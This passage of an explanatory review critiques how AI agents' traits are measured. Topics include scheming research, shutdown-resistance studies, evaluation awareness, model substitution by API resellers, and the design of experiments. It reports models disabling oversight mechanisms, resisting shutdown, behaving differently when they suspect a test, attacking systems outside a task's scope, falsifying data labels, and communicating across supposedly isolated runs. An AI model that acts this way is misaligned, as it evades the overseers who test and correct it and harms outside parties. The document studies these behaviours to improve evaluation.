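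The result holds only for a programming language in which the extra steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than these three, and support this with qualitative arguments about human biases. The result also applies only to inference from behaviour alone. Developers of an LLM know how they trained it and can examine its weights, which may make some explanations much more plausible than others.

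People still judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. A researcher who says that an agent skipped its tests to save effort also relies on such assumptions. They may be reasonable, but they belong in the researcher's report alongside context invariance and stationarity.

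Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, since the models might have become better at avoiding detection rather than better behaved.

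### Lessons from ape language research

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raise similar doubts about research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers took such episodes as evidence that apes could combine words into new meanings.

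The psychologist Herbert Terrace began with the same hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers and counted Nim's signs. The recordings showed that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange. The data fitted a much duller explanation, that Nim signed almost at random until someone gave him what he wanted.

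Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming. In their view, researchers report striking anecdotes, use few control conditions, don't clearly state what would count against the hypothesis, and assume the conclusion by using words such as "knows" and "wants". In one set of experiments they discuss, researchers prompted a model to achieve its goal "at all costs". The model then read that its developers had a different goal and that it could disable an oversight mechanism. Models sometimes disabled the mechanism, which shows that they can, but the prompt makes it difficult to tell whether they were pursuing a goal of their own or following an emphatic instruction. A control condition without the emphasis would help.

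Defenders of this research reasonably reply that a single well-documented case can show that a model *can* deceive or disable oversight, even if it doesn't show how often the model would. They add that early warnings are useful when the possible harm is severe and controlled studies take time. Summerfield and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that publishing preliminary findings can be useful, and they give theoretical reasons to expect scheming, such as training on badly specified rewards. Their criticism is most damaging to claims about propensity, which require a rate, a comparison and consideration of a rival explanation.

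### Did models resist being shut down?

One report that Summerfield and colleagues mention became publicly controversial in 2025. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI agents, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that their machine would shut down. Some models prevented the shutdown so that they could continue. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs even when its instructions included "allow yourself to be shut down".

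News coverage often described this as self-preservation. A less dramatic explanation is that the instructions conflicted. The model was told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing, but not which instruction took priority. If this explanation is right, the model resisted because it chose poorly between the two, and the resistance should disappear once the prompt specifies which comes first.

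In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether models resisted shutdown to preserve themselves or because their instructions were ambiguous. When the researchers added a statement that allowing the shutdown took priority over completing the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting.

This is strong evidence against a drive for self-preservation that overrides clear orders in this setting, but weaker evidence that the models had simply misunderstood. A model with a mild tendency to finish what it starts, or even to keep running, might also follow an explicit ranking. Cherep and colleagues' shopping agents likewise had a real tendency to follow nudges, which one sentence in the prompt could largely suppress. Rare cases of resistance also remain possible, since even with none in 100 runs, the true rate could be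 as high as about 3%.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade reported that several models, including Grok 4, prevented shutdown despite explicit instructions not to interfere, up to 97% of the time in some conditions. The rate depended on how clear the instruction was, whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user's message, and whether the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

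Conflicting instructions therefore explain some of the original finding but probably not all of it. The remaining cases could come from poor instruction-following, a strong tendency to complete tasks, or something closer to self-preservation. Changing one feature of the situation at a time would help separate these explanations. If the model stops resisting when shutdown would leave no task unfinished, a tendency to complete tasks is the better explanation. If it still resists, and resists more when the shutdown is permanent, self-preservation becomes more plausible. However, a model that imitates stories about machines refusing to be switched off would show the same pattern.

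## What if the agent recognises that it is being tested?

Palisade's shutdown warnings were part of an experiment, and a model may have recognised this. If it did, its resistance shows how it responds to a staged shutdown, and it might respond differently to a real one.

A risk evaluator wants to know how often a system will break a rule in ordinary use, but every test of a propensity only records behaviour under test conditions. Some differences between tests and ordinary use are easy to reduce, for instance by testing on tasks from real users. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, voiced or not, that it is probably being tested. This is harder to deal with, because more tests only give more data on how the model behaves in tests.

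A model's output depends only on its context, so it can recognise a test only through cues in what it reads, such as a web address ending in "example.com" or a tool result that looks invented. These cues can affect a run in several ways:

- cues → recognition → behaviour
- cues → recognition → voiced suspicion
- cues → behaviour, without any recognition

For example, an agent may delete files more freely in a folder called "demo" because demo files are worth little, without suspecting a test.

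A model that recognises a test may follow rules more closely because somebody is checking, or less closely because nothing real is at stake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in which other language models simulated every tool, so no real network was within reach. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge's scope, such as attacking open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked this out, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. But in earlier security incidents, before acting out of scope, other developers'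 models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, so an agent can respond to a suspected test even when there isn't one.

### How well models tell tests from real use

Researchers can measure recognition by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual measure is AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfectly separating tests from real use scores 1.

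*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found two problems with this method. Needham and colleagues had chosen their questions for how well they worked on GPT-4.1, and those questions worked poorly on some other models. Judges' ratings also depended on which model had written the transcripts. When six models each judged transcripts from all six, every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A judge can therefore appear to detect tests when it is partly detecting the writing style of the model that produced the transcript. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model and partly corrected for authorship.

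Both studies measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. Asking suggests to the model that it may be in a test, a possibility that an agent fixing a bug may otherwise never consider.

Researchers can also look for recognition in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared activations on 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. They took the average difference as a direction and used it to build a probe, a detector that scores new prompts by how far their activations lie along that direction.

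Developers more often count the statements in a model's written reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported such a count for an experimental training run in September 2025. Apollo later made one for Astra.

| Models | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, Needham and colleagues | Asking | AUROC up to 0.83, or 0.95 on agent transcripts |
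| 12 models, Li and colleagues | Asking | AUROC 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Six open models, Heidari and colleagues | Activations | AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer |
| The same six models | Voiced suspicion | 0.2% to 6.1% of answers |
| Experimental OpenAI training run | Voiced suspicion | Rose from 2% to 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, during training | Voiced suspicion | Rose from 20% to 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding tasks | Voiced suspicion | 9.6% of runs |
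| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests | Voiced suspicion | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort |

The rates of voiced suspicion come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. Astra's own rate varies fivefold across these tests. Comparisons within one test are safer, and they suggest that newer models voice suspicion more often. On the same coding tasks as Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol voiced suspicion in 2.8% of runs. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of runs and Astra in 41.1% at the same effort setting. Anthropic also reports a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for its earlier models.

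### Experiments that change recognition

None of these measurements shows that recognition affects behaviour. For that, an experimenter has to change recognition and see whether behaviour follows.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, first wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. In one pair, both versions asked for a misleading post about vaccines, but one was for a plausible health forum and the other for a site with "mockplatform.example" in its address. The artificial addresses made the output of the three models they tested more likely to express suspicion of a test. But a misleading post also does less harm on a mock site than on a real forum, so a model could comply more readily for that reason alone.

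Changing the model instead of the prompt avoids this problem. Abdelnabi and Salem trained a probe on passages where the models wrote that they might be undergoing a test, then edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken the pattern the probe had found, a technique known as steering. On the paired requests, strengthening the pattern raised the rate of such statements in QwQ-32B from 17.7% to 57.9%, and weakening it lowered the rate to 0.8%.

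Behaviour changed much less consistently. On the paired requests and on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, steering did not significantly change how often the models complied. Elsewhere, steering towards awareness made models carry out more harmful tasks that were plainly hypothetical. On tasks with realistic data, steering Qwen3-32B away from awareness doubled the number of harmful tasks it carried out. So recognising a test seems able to make a model less or more careful, depending on the model and the task.

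Developers have run similar experiments on their own models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes steering that suppressed the model's representations of tests and monitoring. The steered model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, but steering had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

Steering may also change more than recognition. In one passage that Abdelnabi and Salem used as an example of awareness, the model suspects a test and resolves to "stay firm and refuse". A direction learned from such passages could carry caution as well as awareness. Strong steering can also damage a model. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some settings. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would help show how much of a change in behaviour comes from disturbing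 the model at all.

Making tests more realistic does not require tampering with the model. For the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, kept each real conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from there with simulated tool results. To check realism, it showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of one real and one simulated run and asked it to pick the real one. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing.

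Astra voiced suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so the gap may be partly due to differences between Astra and those models rather than to the simulation. The study also used only one level of realism, so it doesn't show how recognising a test affects behaviour. Running Astra on the same tasks with a cruder simulator would provide a comparison.

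### Comparing suspicious and unsuspicious runs

An easier check is to split the runs by whether the agent said it suspected a test. In the coding simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model voiced suspicion, Astra received about 57% fewer. This makes it less likely that voiced suspicion explains Astra's better record, but the check has two weaknesses.

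Suspicion does not arise at random, so comparing suspicious runs with the others can give a misleading estimate of its effect. Abdelnabi and Salem found that QwQ-32B carried out the harmful instruction in 16.4% of cases where it voiced suspicion and 38.8% of cases where it did not. They attribute the gap to the tasks, because the ones that aroused no suspicion were probably less harmful. If suspicion itself lowered compliance by 22 points, raising its rate by 40 points through steering should have lowered compliance by about 9 points. They found no significant change, although their test set was small and they could have missed one.

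The tendency that a researcher wants to measure can also be part of the reason an agent voices suspicion that it is being tested. An agent that is already considering a forbidden shortcut has a reason to wonder whether anybody is watching.

The other weakness is that a model may recognise the test without saying so. Anthropic reports that evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 is significant and "not always verbalized". It had already acted on this concern with Claude Haiku 4.5 (Willison, 2025). That model voiced suspicion in many runs of a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and murder. Because the scenarios were all variations on three stories, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the test in the runs where it said nothing, and it withheld the full results.

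Heidari and colleagues tested the link between silence and recognition by comparing the probe's score for each prompt with whether the model voiced suspicion. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no higher than a random direction could achieve. The correlations were low partly because the models rarely voiced suspicion. If 6% of answers voice suspicion, even a perfect match produces a rank correlation of only about 0.41. Still, the result doesn't support assuming that the model was unaware in silent runs.

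### What an invented test could tell us

Suppose an agent does 1,000 test runs in which it could break a rule. All the counts here are invented.

| | Runs | Rule broken | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced suspicion | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Silent | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 34 | 3.4% |

It is tempting to take 5% as the rate in ordinary use. To see what the data really imply, let Y₁ be a run's outcome if the agent recognises the test and Y₀ its outcome if it does not, with 1 for a broken rule and 0 otherwise. Let a be the share of runs with recognition, and Δ the average of Y₁ − Y₀ in those runs. Runs without recognition already show Y₀, so

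test rate = ordinary rate + a × Δ

and therefore

ordinary rate = test rate − a × Δ

This assumes that the test tasks otherwise match ordinary ones and that the agent never suspects a test in ordinary use. The test gives the first term, 3.4%, but not Δ, because when the agent recognises the test, nobody observes what it would have done otherwise.

If silence means that the agent was unaware, we observe Y₀ directly in 600 runs, with 30 violations. The other 400 runs could have had anywhere from 0 to 400 violations if the agent had not recognised the test. The ordinary rate is therefore between 3% (30/1,000) and 43% (430/1,000).

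If the agent had also recognised the test in 200 of the silent runs, there would be 600 aware runs and only 400 informative ones. The lower limit would fall to zero, because all 30 violations in silent runs could be among the aware runs. The upper limit would rise to 630/1,000, because all 30 could instead be among the unaware runs, and the agent could have broken the rule in all 600 aware runs if it had not recognised the test.

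Assumptions about what recognition does can narrow these bounds.

| Assumption about recognition | If silent runs are unaware | If 200 silent runs are aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% to 43% | 0% to 63% |
| It never causes a violation | 3.4% to 43% | 3.4% to 63% |
| It never prevents a violation | 3% to 3.4% | 0% to 3.4% |
| It never causes a violation, and prevents at most 5 per 100 aware runs | 3.4% to 5.4% | 3.4% to 6.4% |

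The test rate of 3.4% is a lower bound on the rate outside tests if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test, and an upper bound if it breaks rules because it thinks nothing is real. An experiment that limits the size of this effect is valuable. In the last row, it reduces the upper limit from 63% to 6.4%, even with 200 runs in which the agent recognises the test without saying so.

Apollo reasoned the same way about its Astra results. In one test, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, but Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model's outputs often mentioned that it might be being tested and Apollo had little time for testing.

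### Is evaluation awareness over-read?

Some researchers think that these concerns are exaggerated, because apparent recognition of a test may only be sensitivity to its format. Benchmark questions tend to have a fixed format that ordinary conversations lack. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied format and context separately and found that standard probes mostly tracked format. The probes failed when one kind of prompt was given the other's format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that the same study did find a signal of context when it trained the probe on pairs of prompts that separated context from format. The criticism therefore weakens many measurements of recognition but does not show that recognition is absent.

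Test results can misrepresent an agent's behaviour in ordinary use even if the agent doesn't recognise that it is being tested. If it is more careful whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark, the rate measured in tests will be wrong for ordinary prompts.

A high AUROC can also make a model's judgements seem more certain than they are. A model with a score of about 0.88, close to the best that Li and colleagues measured, might flag 80% of tests and 20% of real runs. If one run in a thousand is a test, only about 0.4% of the flagged runs will be tests. An agent that wanted to misbehave only when unobserved would need much stronger cues to tell tests from real runs. Some tests do supply such cues, and a model may misjudge how rare tests are.

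Another view is that models recognise tests but behave much the same anyway. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff take this view in their 2026 paper, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, and the steering results for deception in Claude Mythos Preview are consistent with it. Results from a trap that OpenAI set inside very difficult hacking challenges also fit, and suggest that awareness does not guarantee good behaviour. In these challenges, an agent could cheat by attacking a server outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reasoned about how the trap was built, yet it mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort.

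The evidence for small effects is reassuring about common behaviours but less so about rare ones. If the agent had recognised the test in half of Apollo's runs, and recognition had lowered the falsification rate in those runs by one percentage point, the rate without recognition would be about 0.67%, four times the 0.17% Apollo observed.

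## Is it the same subject from one run to the next, and are the runs independent?

Apollo's count of 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs implies a rate between about 0.10% and 0.27%, allowing for sampling error alone. That interval assumes that the same model produced all 10,000 runs and that no run affected another. Most researchers reach a model through a provider's API, so they cannot inspect the weights to check that the model stayed the same. Whether the runs are independent depends on what they share, which may be more than the experimenter intended.

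### One name, several models

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) use "model substitution" to mean that a provider serves a different model from the one it advertises. The substitute may be a smaller model, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned or quantised version of the advertised one. Quantising stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and computation. A provider may substitute models without dishonest intent, for example by sending requests to a less busy variant when demand is high.

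Faults can have a similar effect. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, note that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone noticed, and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. They also mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok on X. A provider's hidden system prompt acts as part of the harness, not the weights, and the researcher did not write it and cannot read it.

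These problems are more likely to affect agents than chatbots because each agent run makes many calls. Suppose a provider sends 10% of calls to a substitute model, chosen at random and independently for each call. A run of 30 calls then has only a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of using the advertised model throughout, so nearly every trace would mix output from two models.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) changed. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months, recorded the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), and looked for lasting shifts. They found 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes.

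If changes arrive at random at those rates, a one-month study of a single endpoint has a 17% chance of including a change at Fireworks and a 6% chance at Chutes. For a study that compares ten models on ten endpoints, the chance of at least one change is 84% at Fireworks and 49% at Chutes. Many of these changes may not matter for traits, because the method can detect a single step of fine-tuning and cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware. The method also needs an API that returns probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

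### Does the endpoint serve the model it names?

Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify its exact version. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave their size or quantisation correctly less than 5% of the time. In earlier work, classifiers trained on writing style told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues used such classifiers to separate quantised models from the originals, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. They tested only the style of single responses, so small differences could still add up over a long agent run.

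Unofficial resellers are a particular risk. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services used in 187 papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these services by *fingerprinting*, which means sending a fixed set of queries and comparing the answers with those of known models. For 11 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model.

The method may have got some of those 11 wrong. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, but a reseller trying to save money has no reason to supply a more expensive model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a match as supporting evidence, not proof.

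Passing an identity check does not guarantee the same behaviour either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37% through the resellers and 83.8% through Google's own API. Under one method of getting around refusals, its harmfulness score was about 0.67 through the resellers and 0.90 through Google, so a safety researcher using a reseller would have underestimated how readily Google's model complies with harmful requests.

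Honest providers also choose different values for *temperature*, the setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token, and some penalise repetition or add a default system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish these differences from substitution. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how improbable each returned text is under it. A provider's settings shift the whole batch of texts together, so the method fits one temperature to the batch to absorb that shift. It then counts the texts that remain improbable, because a substitute model adds such texts.

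When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 honest endpoints, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. But in one setting, it never detected 10% substitution when an earlier Qwen release from the developer's own platform stood in for the current one, which is the kind of switch a silent update would make.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) earlier warned that a provider could recognise unusual audit prompts and send them to the genuine model, or mix models to hide the difference. In TokenRhythm's own comparison, the rank-based test never detected 10% substitution when calibrated to tolerate honest variation.

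This tolerance suits a customer who wants to know whether a provider is cheating. A researcher studying traits needs a stricter audit. Two endpoints can pass this one and still be different subjects, because a repetition penalty or an extra system prompt could change how often an agent reruns its tests.

### Identifying a model by how it works

Most of these audits read answers to direct questions, but inside a coding agent the harness supplies much of the model's context and controls what happens next. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, introduce LIDAR, which identifies the model from how the agent carries out small coding tasks. There are three tasks, each in two versions:

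- In VERIFY, the agent fixes a function that mishandles blank text. One version leaves testing up to the agent, and the other tells it to run the tests.
- In RECOVER, the agent has to run the tests before fixing a bug. In one version, the first test run fails with a temporary error that a retry would clear.
- In RESOLVE, the agent implements a specification. In one version, an outdated test contradicts it.

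The agent does each of the six versions in a fresh session, and the six traces together count as one sample. LIDAR converts them into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent ran a relevant check after its last edit. It then compares the sample with 15 reference samples per model, collected in the same harness.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families. The first two columns of results below show how often each method ranked the right model first. For the last two columns, they removed eight models from the references, used four to tune a detector of unknown models, and kept the other four for the final test.

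| Harness | LIDAR | Best earlier method | Known models identified and accepted | Unknown models wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 12.3% |

When unknown models are possible, LIDAR fails to confirm a genuine model in 24% to 29% of samples, so one failed check is weak evidence of substitution. Wang, Xie and colleagues have not tested it on an agent that switches models partway through a run, as would happen with call-by-call routing.

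The results are also relevant to whether models have traits. In example runs of VERIFY without the instruction to test, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the file first, and MiniMax M3 ran the unit tests. These are single runs, but LIDAR could identify models this accurately only if many such habits recurred.

LIDAR fits separate references for each harness, so its accuracy shows that a model's habits recur within one harness, but not that they persist when the harness changes. Identification also does not depend mainly on one broad trait. The most informative group of measurements supplied only 10% to 12% of the evidence in a typical identification, and it took 25 to 31 groups to reach 80%. Removing VERIFY in the ablation lowered average accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points. A model can therefore be easy to recognise without being unusually diligent or careless.

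### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

The same request can produce different outputs even if the model's weights never change. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and at ordinary temperatures the software draws one at random using these probabilities. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

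In practice the probabilities themselves vary slightly, because computers round numbers and a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, because each step rounds down, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations, so another user's traffic can alter a researcher's result. Successive requests may also go to different GPUs, the chips that run the model.

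These differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues looked for prompts that lead to such near ties by sending each candidate three times at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that gave more than one answer. For most of the commercial APIs they tested, they found enough of these prompts with fewer than 1,500 requests. A longer output has more chances to reach a near tie. If each token has a 0.05% chance of changing between runs, an output of 2,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one change, and the model generates every later token from a different context.

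A fixed seed does not guarantee that two runs will match. The seed makes the software repeat the same random draws, but the same draw can select a different token if the probabilities have changed. For example, suppose the software picks "test" whenever the draw is below that token's probability. A draw of 0.6001 selects "test" if its probability is 0.6002, but another token if it is 0.6000. The seed also does not control a live website or other sources of chance in the environment.

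Measuring propensities at temperature zero can also make a slight preference look like a firm habit. Suppose that after an edit a model gives 51% probability to running the tests and 49% to finishing. At temperature zero it will almost always run the tests, but at temperature one it will skip them about half the time. The rate measured at temperature zero may therefore not describe a product that runs at a higher temperature.

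### What repeated runs measure

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measured repeatability by having agents attempt each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. For T tasks, its score for consistent outcomes is

C = (1/T) × Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where p̂ₜ is the share of successful runs on task t. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or fails in all five, scores 1 on that task. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. With only five runs the score is somewhat generous, because an agent whose success is a coin toss will average 0.2 instead of zero.

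Outcome consistency was low in all 15 models, and the newest ones were not reliably more consistent across both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task, although consistent failure could also raise a small model's consistency score.

Across runs, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. A trait like "runs tests at some point" will therefore probably be easier to measure than "runs tests after the last edit", although the second is the better sign of diligence.

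Repeated runs show how much one system varies on the same task during the period when they were run. If all five runs happen within an hour, their agreement is weak evidence of how the system will behave next month, when the endpoint may have changed.

### Change within a run

Even with fixed weights, an agent acts on different information late in a run than it does early on. By step 100, its context may contain earlier mistakes, a summary in place of the original instructions, and notes from previous runs. An average over the whole run may therefore describe neither the agent's early behaviour nor its late behaviour.

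Perrier and Bennett measured drift in agents' descriptions of themselves. Drift in actions is harder to measure, because comparing early steps with late ones can be misleading. Suppose an agent fails to check 5% of its edits on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones, whatever the step. If half the tasks are easy and end before step 20, the overall rate will be 10% in the early steps and 15% afterwards. The agent will seem to grow careless because only hard tasks remain after step 20.

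Perrier and Bennett's score for recovery can help explain drift that is real. After a correction, it is

R = 1 − (distance from the original state after the correction) / (distance before it)

They apply it to descriptions, but it works for behaviour too. For example, an agent might check 80% of its edits at first and 40% of comparable edits late in the run. If repeating the original instructions brings the rate back to 70%, the distance from the initial rate falls from 40 points to 10, so R is 0.75. Restoring text would then reverse most of the drift, which suggests that the drift came from the context rather than from a lasting change in the agent.

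### Runs that share something

Persistent memory and shared files also link runs, because what an agent writes in one run can affect another. A cache that returns a stored response to a repeated request makes two runs partly copies of each other. Even runs that don't communicate tend to have similar outcomes if they use the same task or the same faulty server.

Correlated runs contain less information than independent ones. Suppose n runs fall into equal groups of m, such as 50 runs in each shared workspace, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same group. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent runs by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so the effective sample size is

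n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 runs in 20 workspaces of 50, a correlation of only 0.1 between runs in the same workspace reduces the effective sample by a factor of 5.9, to about 169 runs. If the agents break a rule in 10% of runs, the margin of error is 4.5 percentage points, rather than the 1.9 that 1,000 independent runs would give. Adding runs to the same 20 workspaces could never raise the effective sample above 200 (20/0.1), but adding workspaces could. LIDAR's rule of counting six traces as one sample avoids this kind of overcounting.

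The formula corrects the margin of error, but interference can also bias the estimate. Suppose isolated agents break a rule in 10% of audited runs and 30% of unaudited ones. If audited agents leave notes about the audits in a shared folder, and half of the unaudited agents read them and behave as if audited, the unaudited rate falls to 20%. The apparent effect of audits is then 10 percentage points instead of 20, and adding more runs would not correct the error.

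In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. For estimating how a single agent tends to behave, these runs are closer to one observation of a group than to 1,200 independent observations. Data from only one group also can't be used to estimate ρ.

The barrier between a test and the outside world can also fail. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The protocol therefore described the environment of those runs incorrectly. Researchers can still learn from such runs if the logs record which outside systems the models could reach, because they can then analyse each run under its actual conditions.

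## How should an experiment on an agent's traits be designed?

The linter experiment is the only one that Koley and Thiruvengadam describe in any detail. It has not been run yet, so the plan can still be improved. It combines three phrasings of the goal, three tool costs and three audit probabilities into 27 conditions. Testing each condition on three model families, with five seeds per family, takes 405 runs.

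### What 405 runs can detect

Each family gets 135 runs, with 45 at each level of a factor. If agents break the linter's rule in about 20% of runs, the standard error of the rate at one level is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 45) ≈ 0.06

or 6 percentage points. The difference between two levels, such as no audits and frequent audits, has a standard error of about 8.4 points. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of audits on one family, audits would have to cut the violation rate from 20% to about 2%. A single condition has only five runs per family, so its violation rate can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on.

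The outline also omits the number of coding tasks. If all 405 runs use one repository, they cannot show whether the results hold in another. The design uses only one harness, so it cannot separate the models' contribution from the harness's.

### The other assays

The linter experiment is an example of what Koley and Thiruvengadam call a trait assay. They propose nine, including one that checks whether the other measurements still hold after paraphrasing. The table lists the other eight.

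| Trait | What the experimenter varies | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Whether the prompt asks for a confidence level | Gap between stated confidence and accuracy |
| Over-assumption | How much the task leaves unspecified; whether the agent can ask | How often it asks for clarification or grounds its answer in evidence |
| Laziness or diligence | Tool cost, time pressure, available shortcuts | Depth and coverage of its search |
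| Pursuing a proxy goal | Proxy and true rewards; visibility of constraints | How often it exploits the proxy |
| Deception | Reward for misreporting; audit probability | How often it deceives |
| Constraint obedience | Tightness and visibility of constraints; conflicting goals | Violations per minute |
| Tool prudence | A risky tool that offers a dry run | Unsafe calls, and checks made beforehand |
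| Persistence | Interruptions and delayed rewards | Keeping to the plan, and recovering |

The preprint requires every assay to meet thresholds for reliability, invariance to harmless changes, causal robustness and separability between models. These criteria are sensible, but the preprint doesn't give a numerical threshold for any of them.

This weakens its commendable promise to withdraw claims of inherent obedience if the differences "vanish under reliability/invariance tests". If one family breaks the rule in 20% of runs and another in 30%, an experiment of this size will find a significant difference only about half the time. So a real difference could easily vanish by chance when someone repeats the experiment.

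### A larger design with two harnesses

A better design would use two levels of each factor instead of three, which leaves eight conditions. Three models would each attempt 50 tasks in every condition under each of two harnesses, for 2,400 runs. The outcome would be whether a run breaks the rule or disables the linter, not the number of violations per minute. The table compares standard errors, in percentage points, for violation rates near 20%.

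| Quantity | Original, 405 runs | Repaired, 2,400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two models | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Effect of one factor on one model | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| Difference between two models in that effect | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Change in the model difference between harnesses | Cannot estimate | 4.0 |

These figures treat the runs as independent, but all the conditions share the same 50 tasks. The final intervals should therefore come from resampling whole tasks, not single runs.

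Cost is not much of an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues spent $216 on model fees for the final runs of their nine-cell grid, or at most 24 cents per attempt at a task. At that rate, 2,400 attempts would cost at most $576.

### Fixing the harness or varying it

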